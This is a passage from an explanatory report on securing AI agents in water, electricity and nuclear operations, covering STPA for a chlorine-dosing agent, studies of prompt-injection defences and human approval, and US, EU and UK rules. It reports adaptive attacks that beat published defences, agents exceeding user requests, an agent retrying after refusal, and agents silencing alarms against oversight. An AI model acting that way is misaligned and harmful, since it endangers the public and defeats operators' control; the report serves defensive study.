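The agencies recommend that the plant send data out to the AI, so that the AI never needs a standing connection into the plant. Where data goes to a business network, they favour one-way transfer. Some plants enforce this with a "data diode", hardware that can transmit in only one direction. An agent receiving the data can read the pump's temperature but cannot send a command back through the diode. If it proposes a change, a person has to enter it, or the utility has to build a separate, narrow channel.

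One-way transfer does not protect data after it leaves. The agencies give priority to network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years. These would also help an attacker build the accurate plant simulation needed to practise an attack. Pressure and flow readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain patterns that reveal how the plant works. An operator should therefore find out whether its AI supplier trains models on plant data and which country's laws the supplier must obey.

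If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA advises setting the thresholds for this switch in advance. Conventional automation is usually the better first choice because it can take over at any hour without calling in staff, but it has to stay installed and working.

Manual control also depends on staff who remember how to do it. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. A water utility could run one shift a month without its agent, with operators testing the chlorine by hand, reading the flow meter and calculating the pump setting themselves. The utility would then discover any gaps in their skills while the agent was still available.

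### STPA for a chlorine-dosing agent

A plant's controls can work individually but fail in combination. To find such problems, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues developed. Analysts use STPA to look for unsafe control as well as broken parts, because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. Its security extension, STPA-Sec, covers attacks, and a related method, CAST, helps investigators explain past incidents.

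Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, work out how each control action could be unsafe, and look for possible causes.

Suppose a water plant treats 500 cubic metres an hour and normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. An agent reads the plant's chlorine analysers, laboratory results and the weather forecast, and proposes a new dose when it predicts that the water will change. An operator approves or rejects each proposal. The figures in this example are invented.

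The losses are illness or injury among customers and an interruption to the town's water supply. The two hazards that could cause illness are water leaving the plant with too little chlorine to kill germs and water leaving with too much chlorine.

In the control loop, the agent sends its proposal to the operator, who enters an approved dose into the controller. The controller multiplies the dose by the flow to set the pump, which at normal settings adds 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour. The water then spends half an hour in a tank before it reaches the final analyser, whose readings go back to the controller, the operator and the agent.

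That half-hour delay is dangerous. If the agent sees no effect from an increase and proposes another every ten minutes, the operator may approve two unnecessary increases before the first shows up in the readings.

STPA identifies four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the agent's proposals, they could look like this:

| Type of unsafe action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
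| Missing when needed | A storm washes organic matter into the river, which uses up chlorine, but the agent proposes no increase | If chlorine after the tank falls below 0.5 milligrams per litre, the controller sounds an alarm and raises the dose without the agent |
| Unsafe when given | A dirty analyser reads too low, and the agent proposes a dangerously high dose | The controller rejects any dose outside 1 to 3 milligrams per litre, and the operator tests the water by hand before approving a change |
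| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves an increase three hours late, when the river has cleared | Each proposal expires after 15 minutes |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The higher dose ends while dirty water is still arriving, or continues for days | The dose returns to normal only after two analysers confirm the recovery, and the operator reviews a raised dose every two hours |

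The 3-milligram limit protects customers only if the agent cannot change it. It should be set in the controller's program, which the agent has no permission to edit, and a key switch should block remote reprogramming.

A fixed limit also catches mistakes and attacks that have nothing to do with AI. In February 2021, a water plant operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and quickly reversed the change. Officials blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. A controller that rejected such a high setting would have prevented the change in either case.

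Even this limit can fail if the controller receives a wrong reading. Suppose the flow drops to 100 cubic metres an hour at night, but the flow meter sticks at 500. The controller keeps adding a kilogram of chlorine an hour, so the water gets 10 milligrams per litre while the screen still shows a dose of 2. The plant therefore needs a separate analyser and switch that stop the dosing pump when the measured chlorine is too high, whatever the main controller is doing.

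Stopping the pump creates the opposite hazard, because untreated water could then reach customers. The same safety system should close the plant's outlet, so the town can draw on stored water while staff find the fault. Before installing the agent, the utility should know that the plant cannot stop safely when the storage tank is nearly empty.

Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action. The agent might propose 20 milligrams instead of 2 because of a dirty analyser, a misplaced decimal point or a forged bulletin claiming that the latest chlorine delivery is weak. The fixed limit blocks the proposal in all three cases.

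The limit would still allow 1.2 milligrams when the water needs 2.8. Protection then depends on the low-chlorine alarm and the controller's automatic increase. STPA can reveal this dependence, but it doesn't estimate how often the alarm will fail. It can also miss hazards that the analysts leave out of their diagram.

### Advice for electricity, nuclear power and water

For electricity, *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory and the consultancy ScottMadden, offers grid operators a practical set of questions, including whether they can take over without restarting the system. It treats AI as an assistant to human judgement and sorts its uses into four levels by the consequences of failure. The workbook suggests switching to cautious, rule-based operation instead of halting when the AI's output goes outside set bounds, and keeping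 traditional controls running as a backup for critical functions.

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is more enthusiastic. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) says these techniques have been proven to be able to improve real-time decisions. That claim covers machine learning in general, so it is weak support for letting a language-model agent operate the grid.

Nuclear organisations have done more work on how AI fits with existing safety practice, but most proposed uses in nuclear plants are still pilots, according to a 2025 publication by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The publication leaves safety and security to a separate document. A paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) offers principles for developing AI for nuclear uses but states that they are neither requirements nor guidance.

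The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. An NRC official said it was harder to verify whether people can understand an AI system's decisions, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Another difficulty, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is that many of the guides cover tests and monitoring that people carry out by hand. If nobody works in a control room, guides on keeping it habitable might need to focus on protecting equipment instead.

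Regulators, plant operators and technologists considered some of these questions in an international exercise on AI that detects anomalies in live reactor data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants saw potential for the AI to detect problems earlier and improve safety margins. For high-stakes decisions, they wanted several different barriers and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They concluded that a good explanation from the AI would not be enough on its own.

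The participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This could make the plant more productive but would leave less time to correct the AI's errors. An operator that uses better monitoring to reduce its safety margin may end up no safer than before.

WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, passed the joint OT guidance to utilities the day after its release, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). WaterISAC also warned that attackers increasingly target industrial controls. Because the guidance uses a generator as its worked example, a water utility that relies on it must decide for itself what a safe chlorine limit or a safe stop would be.

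### The case for automation, and how much authority remains

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has seen large electricity users cut their demand or make it swing rapidly within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026). The American Public Power Association quotes NERC's John Moura as saying operators and generators now have to do things "they were never originally designed to do at this scale and pace".

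These are strong arguments for automation but weaker ones for language-model agents, which may also be too slow. Relays and conventional controllers are better suited to a disturbance that lasts seconds. An agent could help in the minutes or hours before or after it by sorting hundreds of alarms, looking for the cause and suggesting which equipment to check first.

Scarce staff may be a better reason to use agents. If one person looks after six pumping stations at night, an agent could watch all six, wake that person when needed, and present the relevant readings in order. This could make the service safer even if the agent had no authority to act. The benefit would shrink if the utility dismissed the people it needed for manual operation.

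The OT guidance doesn't set a single maximum level of authority. Read together with the Five Eyes agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, it leaves roughly this much room:

| Degree of authority | What the guidance leaves open | Example at a water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Most uses, preferably with data that the plant sends out | The agent watches for unusual chlorine readings |
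| Advises | Uses in which staff can check the advice, but no safety decisions by language models | The agent suggests cleaning an analyser that disagrees with a hand test |
| Acts after approval | Low-risk changes, with fixed limits and a working fallback | The agent loads a new pumping schedule after the operator approves it |
| Acts alone | Very little: CISA advises limiting active control without human involvement, but does not ban it | The agent alternates two identical pumps to even out wear |

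The NRC's scale, as the IAEA describes it, divides the last row further. At level 3, the machine decides under human supervision, while at level 4 it decides without human intervention. Alternating two pumps might be acceptable at level 3 if the operator can see each change and a conventional controller stops the agent from switching both off.

The chlorine agent is harder to justify, because choosing a dose that protects people from germs is a safety decision in any ordinary sense. The operator's approval and the fixed limit reduce the danger, but a cautious utility would have a conventional controller or a well-tested predictive model calculate the dose. The agent could still warn the operator of a coming storm and collect the readings needed to check the calculation.

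## How well do the proposed safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tested many of the baseline practices, but usually one at a time and in simulated office work. A useful test measures both how often attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still finish, because a safeguard that blocked every action would stop all attacks but also prevent the agent from doing any work.

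Tests of a safeguard also need to include attackers who adapt to it, as real ones would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In the developers' own tests, most of these defences had shown near-zero attack success rates.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, which helps and adds little to an operator's running costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports six times fewer failures on direct injections for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained using an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the trained model as still highly capable.

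A determined attacker can still get past the safeguards. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 100 simulated scenarios. The attacker had to make the agent take a specific action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the task was to book a tutoring session.

| Model | Scenarios lost within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
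|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% each | 99% each |

The test conditions were harsher than most real ones. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' separate protections, and many of the actions were harmless, so a model might have carried them out even if it would refuse an obviously dangerous command. A utility might also spot 150 strange notices from one supplier. But the results for the last three models, all open-weight, should worry any operator that plans to run such a model on its own servers. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training alone is probably not enough.

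### Filters, separation and narrow permissions

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. One, PIGuard, filters incoming text for hidden instructions. With the small, older model GPT-4o-mini, it stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The table shows results for adaptive attacks on the same model. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack.

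| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against narrow permissions | 7.7% | Up to 7 percentage points |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

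The two filters made the agent complete so many fewer ordinary tasks because they also removed harmless text that it needed. DRIFT lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks too, from 70.2% to 45.6% for an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The share of attacks that got past PIGuard also depended on the user's request, rising from 17.3% when the user specified everything to 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to a document. A maintenance agent told to "deal with supplier notices" is therefore more vulnerable than one told exactly what to do. A utility could instead ask it to list the part numbers in each notice, which is safer but leaves more work for the staff.

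A stricter approach is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses the actions. CaMeL, a design that Hayum and colleagues recommend to CAISI as an example, works roughly like this:

1. A model plans the whole task before anything from outside reaches it. For a supplier notice, the plan might be to read the notice, extract a part number and order that part.
2. A second model reads the notice and extracts the number. It cannot change the plan.
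3. Conventional software records where each value came from and checks it against a rule before using it. It might reject any part number that is not in the manufacturer's catalogue.

A malicious notice could still make the agent order the wrong part from the catalogue. Free text is harder to protect, because a false description of a fault may not break any rule that software can check. Hayum and colleagues therefore want people to review such text.

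According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind it guards against. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as much text, which makes the model more expensive to run. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models they tested.

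Narrow permissions have made attacks succeed less often in several tests. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. The one kind of adaptive attack they tried succeeded 2.6% of the time, but a better one might succeed more often. Progent also made this agent much less useful and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. Many of the extra calls probably come from using a model to write new permissions for each task. A utility whose agent does the same few jobs every day could write the permissions once, by hand.

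### Do people catch bad actions?

Official guidance relies on human approval for the most serious actions, but the evidence that it works is poor. The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

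Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so blocking those as well would have raised the rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells auto mode, and its testers worked on practice projects where a mistake could not hurt them. A plant engineer who knows the pumps and is accountable for the result should do better, though the study did not measure how much. Other research is consistent with the study's findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort and when they viewed AI favourably.

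Setting rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved every action individually let through about 40% of those seven. People who had first written rules for each type of action let through about 60%, mostly because they chose "ask me" in their rules and then approved the actions when asked.

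Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. Refusing a request may not stop the agent. A software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent then tried another approach.

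Automated review can also miss actions that nobody authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a test of 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had authorised. This is a secondary account, but it is compatible with Anthropic's result, because a clearly dangerous command is much easier to recognise than a plausible but unauthorised one, such as a false work order. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

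### When the agent's workload grows tenfold

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and sends 5% of them for approval, someone has to make 100 decisions. At three minutes each, they take five hours, which one person can manage. If the agent takes on ten times as much work and the approval share and review time stay the same, the decisions take 50 hours a day.

| Arrangement | Requests a day | Time for each | Review time a day | Actions nobody reviews |
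|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 1,900 |
| Hire more reviewers | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 50 hours | 19,000 |
| Keep one reviewer and hurry | 1,000 | 18 seconds | 5 hours | 19,000 |
| Keep one reviewer and send only 0.5% | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 19,900 |

If the agent works every day, 50 hours of daily review would occupy almost nine full-time staff, which could easily cancel the savings from using it. Faster reviews would require fewer staff but leave them too little time to open the pump's manual, let alone call the supplier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

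Even the original 100 requests may be too many, since the testers in Anthropic's study performed worst after 50. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that a system that sends five requests a day can be safer than one that sends 500 because someone will read all five.

Sending only 0.5% of actions for approval is therefore the best of the three responses to growth, if the operator can tell which 100 actions matter. Approving a whole plan instead of each step could also reduce the load. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, or just because a plan contains more to object to. The agent must then keep to the approved plan. Hayum and colleagues write that an agent that takes 50 actions and submits three for approval offers an "illusion of oversight".

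### Preventing a bad action or limiting its damage

Training, filters and human approval make a bad action less likely, while backups, isolation and spending limits reduce the harm it can do. Narrow permissions do some of both, because they block certain actions and limit the effects of the rest.

Researchers have tested prevention far more often, but many of their experiments show that it fails when attackers adapt or persist. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which attacks on a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. An agent without a remote-access tool, however, cannot open a remote session no matter how many times an attacker tries. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others made a similar point to CAISI, arguing for at least one layer of fixed rules outside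 the model.

The case for limiting damage is therefore stronger, although much of it rests on reasoning and on accidents. PocketOS lost its live data and backups together, which is a good reason to keep the two apart but shows little about how well operators restore backups under pressure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as "safe but high-maintenance" because staff must configure each new capability.

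Limits help least when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. An engineer still has to spot the false work order, for example, though automated review can reduce the number of such orders that reach the engineer. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when OpenAI's coding agent had full access and 5.8% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model.

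None of these studies tested the whole baseline at a working infrastructure operator. Ma and colleagues used simulated accounts, Narisetty and colleagues used one small model, and Anthropic's testers worked on practice code. Multiplying the safeguards' success rates would not give a reliable estimate of their combined protection, because an attacker who gets past one may find it easier to get past the next. Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers still lack a standard, independent test of permission systems against adaptive attackers.

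### Is "only low-risk tasks" too strict?

The Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which makes much of this uncertainty matter less because failures would do less harm. It also means giving up the benefits of using agents for other tasks, a loss that critics of excessive caution consider too great.

Safeguards can also reduce productivity. Anthropic says business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose it may already have been keener users. Hayum and colleagues expect some organisations to avoid using agents even where agents would be highly productive. Matt Hartman, the former CISA official, told Johnson that security controls should not limit AI's benefits unnecessarily.

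The advice is also in tension with government policy. American agencies helped to write the guide, and about a month later NSPM-11 called for faster adoption of AI in defence and intelligence. A military unit can follow both documents if its agents book travel, but will find that much harder if they help to choose targets.

Defenders may have the strongest objection to requiring human approval, because waiting for it can make a defensive agent too slow to stop an intruder. But under the agencies' test of impact, likelihood and reversibility, cutting off one office laptop for an hour could count as low-risk, while disconnecting a control room could not. The NCSC's doubts about defensive agents are another reason for caution.

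The agencies are cautious mainly because standards and testing methods are immature, and tests of safeguards support this caution. A simple calculation does too. If letting an agent control pumps would save a utility $200,000 a year, and a serious failure would cost $20 million, the change is worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is below 1% a year. To show that with 95% confidence, utilities would need about 300 site-years without a serious failure, far more than a few months at one plant can provide.

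The amounts are invented. A much shorter record would be enough for a failure that costs $200,000, which supports judging tasks by their worst plausible outcome, as the agencies suggest. Three hundred utilities could collect the record in one year, but if they all used the same model, their combined record would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent years. The utility would also keep the $200,000, while its customers would bear much of the $20 million.

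For equipment that can hurt people, the agencies have the better argument for now. Their advice is weaker as a long-term policy because they don't specify what evidence would show that a task is safe enough to hand over. Impatient operators can therefore decide for themselves that the standards have matured, while more cautious ones may never start.

Security rules can also affect which companies can compete. In their review of the comments to CAISI for the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that compliance costs fall harder on small firms. A fixed cost of $100,000, for example, is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. A standard built around one technical design also favours the companies that already sell it. Wallsten and Oh Lam see agent identity as the clearest case, since several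 companies want their own approach to become the foundation of the standard. Only one commenter, the app developers' association ACT, raised the problem directly when it warned against guidance that assumes companies have the resources of a giant cloud company.

Wallsten and Oh Lam expect even a voluntary NIST standard to influence insurance, government contracts and negligence cases, so small firms may have little choice but to follow it. They do not claim that security standards will harm competition overall.

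Small operators face a similar problem when they buy safeguards. A large power company can pay for nine reviewers or a system that triples its model bill, but a town's water utility probably cannot. The town could keep the agent disconnected from the pumps at almost no setup cost, but it would lose any help the agent could have given with them.

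## Which expectations are binding, and who enforces them?

A town's water utility that cannot afford these safeguards can usually run its agent without them. The Five Eyes guide, CISA's principles for operational technology and Singapore's framework deal with agents most directly, and all three are voluntary. The binding rules are mostly older and cover agents only because they apply to any software on certain systems. Many leave out small operators.

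### American rules, sorted by force

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it reach AI agents? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guide and similar advice | Nobody | By name | Nobody |
| CISA's binding directives | Federal civilian agencies | By implication | CISA, with little power to compel |
| Grid-security standards | Companies that run large power stations and the high-voltage grid | By implication | The grid's standards body and federal energy regulator |
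| Incident-reporting law | Many infrastructure organisations, once the final rule takes effect | By implication for attacks, doubtful for accidents | CISA, through subpoenas and the courts |
| Water-system risk assessments | Systems serving more than 3,300 people | By implication | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| New York's order to list AI uses | The state's electric, gas and water companies | As a kind of AI | The state's utility regulator |

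**CISA directives.** CISA can issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies, but CISA official Chris Butera said "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch", according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Other organisations can treat the directives as advice. In its November alert on attackers' AI agents, CISA therefore "urges" organisations to act and recommends one of its directives as a model for deciding which flaws to fix first.

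That directive, BOD 26-04 of June 2026, requires agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. In its announcement, CISA (2026) mentions AI only as something that may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The directive would cover a known flaw in an agent's software, but it does little about an agent with too much access. According to the law-firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the directive does not bind contractors directly, but agencies must review the contracts of those that run their systems.

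Agencies that are bound by these directives often fail to comply fully. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies had not fully carried out a cloud security directive by its June 2025 deadline, and 78 still hadn't in February 2026. The Homeland Security inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make them comply. An agency counted as failing if it missed any mandatory policy, so some may have adopted most of them. However, the missing measures included basic ones such as a second login check.

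Federal agencies have also been slow to inventory their networked devices, which include operational technology. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met White House rules for these inventories. An agency without one cannot be sure which controllers an agent could reach.

Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that a coalition of security companies and infrastructure operators wants CISA to issue a directive to federal agencies specifically on operational technology. The coalition argues that AI makes sophisticated attacks easier, and that federal rules would show private operators what to demand of their suppliers. The proposal followed attacks on water utilities in the summer of 2026, in which intruders changed passwords to disconnect controllers. The coalition does not claim that such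 a directive would have prevented these attacks, and some of its members could gain business from one.

Electricity has the strongest mandatory rules of the American sectors discussed here. NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and the high-voltage network, but generally not the local lines that supply homes.

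The CIP standards don't mention AI agents, but an agent inside a control centre would run on systems they cover. The standards require background checks and training for people with access to the more important systems. A contributor to Energy Central argues that NERC should never rewrite this rule to let an agent count as a vetted person, because nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure of fixing it. In the contributor's view, an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, but the existing standards do not explicitly ban this.

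NERC included AI when it reviewed the standards in 2025. Buchanan (2026) told grid companies in *CIP Roadmap* that attacks on AI tools ranked 18th out of 21 in an industry survey of security risks, behind ransomware, insiders and outdated equipment. The recommended changes to the standards deal with stronger logins, unencrypted communications, cloud services and basic security. None is specific to AI, but they would also limit what a hijacked agent could do.

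The larger gap is that most of the operational technology that runs the grid now lies outside the stricter rules for medium- and high-impact systems, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). FERC (2026) has approved stronger protection for low-impact systems, which should help.

New standards are slow to take effect. In March 2026 FERC approved eleven updated standards that make it easier to run several virtual computers on one machine. NERC had first asked for them in July 2024, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). At the same pace, a standard on agents that NERC requested in December 2026 would take effect in August 2030. NERC can publish guidelines sooner, but its *Primer for Cloud and BCSI Protection* (2025) describes these as "not binding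 norms".

The growth of AI is prompting one new set of grid standards, but these concern the electricity that data centres draw, not the agents that run in them. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to propose rules for large computing loads.

**Incident reports.** The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have a general duty to report to CISA. Some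 sectors have their own rules, such as the reporting orders the Transportation Security Administration gave major pipeline companies after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

It is unclear whether CIRCIA covers an agent's mistakes. US law generally defines a cyber incident as something that endangers a system or its information "without lawful authority". If an attacker hijacks a utility's agent and stops its pumps, that fits the definition. But if the agent stops the pumps by mistake, using an account the utility gave it, the utility could argue that nothing unauthorised happened. Anthropic and Microsoft raised this problem with CAISI.

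A mandatory rule can also produce very few reports. NERC received one report of a qualifying cyber incident in 2025 under the grid's own reporting standard, according to RTO Insider (2026). Either serious incidents were extremely rare or the standard's definition of an incident excludes most of what regulators would want to know.

**Water.** A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers. They must certify the assessment to the EPA, but they don't have to meet a particular security standard. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Federal security rules are therefore weaker for an agent with access to chlorine pumps than for one in a grid control centre.

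### The October 2026 incident practices

The official text closest to a rule about misbehaving agents is also voluntary. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. "SI" is the government's term for AI. The examples include moving physical equipment without authorisation. Because the agent doesn't have to break into anything, the definition covers some accidents that the usual definition of a cyber incident may miss.

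Hijacking an agent does not count as an SI control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that results from a prompt injection or planted backdoor as "instructed", because an attacker directed it. If a water utility's agent silences alarms on its own initiative and leaves staff unable to oversee the plant, that could be an SI control incident, but the same action caused by a supplier notice containing a prompt injection is an ordinary cyber incident. Establishing the cause may take weeks, which could delay reporting if the utility has to choose the right form first.

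The practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the last stage, the organisation coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises NIST's October practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The practices are voluntary, which supports this criticism. Hugging Face disclosed July's attack by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. Under the practices, a developer in OpenAI's position should tell the victim, but they give the victim no way to force it to. A hospital or utility attacked in this way would still need its own logs and staff to find out what had happened.

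### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most direct binding law on AI in infrastructure. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text doesn't name AI agents, but its definition of AI covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy.

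An agent that books repairs or sends bills is unlikely to count as a safety component, even at a water company. One that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main probably would, since the Act's introduction gives pressure monitoring as an example. A chlorine-dosing agent is harder to classify. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health, and a wrong dose would endanger it. But the introduction describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and a treatment plant can't function properly without dosing. Tools used only for cybersecurity are excluded, so these rules could fail to cover a defensive agent even if it cut off the water by making a faulty firewall change.

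The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. Suppliers of infrastructure systems generally check their own compliance. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a utility buys a general-purpose agent and gives it a high-risk safety task, the utility can become subject to the supplier's duties as well.

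A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported to the authorities within two days. National regulators enforce these rules, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an agent that a utility installs in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

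The network-security directive NIS2 already applies through national laws, though many governments missed the October 2024 deadline to pass them. It covers energy, transport, health, water and other sectors, and requires organisations to manage risks to all the networks and information systems they use to provide their services, which by implication includes AI agents. An operator must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

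NIS2 generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, and to some smaller ones that are essential. For large operators, it may matter more than the AI Act until the end of 2027 because it applies whether or not an agent is a safety component.

### The United Kingdom, Australia and China

The UK has no general AI law that covers infrastructure agents. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover them by implication, requiring operators of essential services to take appropriate security measures and report significant incidents within 72 hours. Sector regulators enforce the regulations, with fines of up to £17 million. In drinking water, the regulations apply to suppliers serving 200,000 people or more. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend the regulations to data centres and IT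 service companies and require a first incident report within 24 hours. Operators should check which of the bill's provisions have taken effect. The government's 2025 code of practice on AI security, the basis for the ETSI standard, is voluntary.

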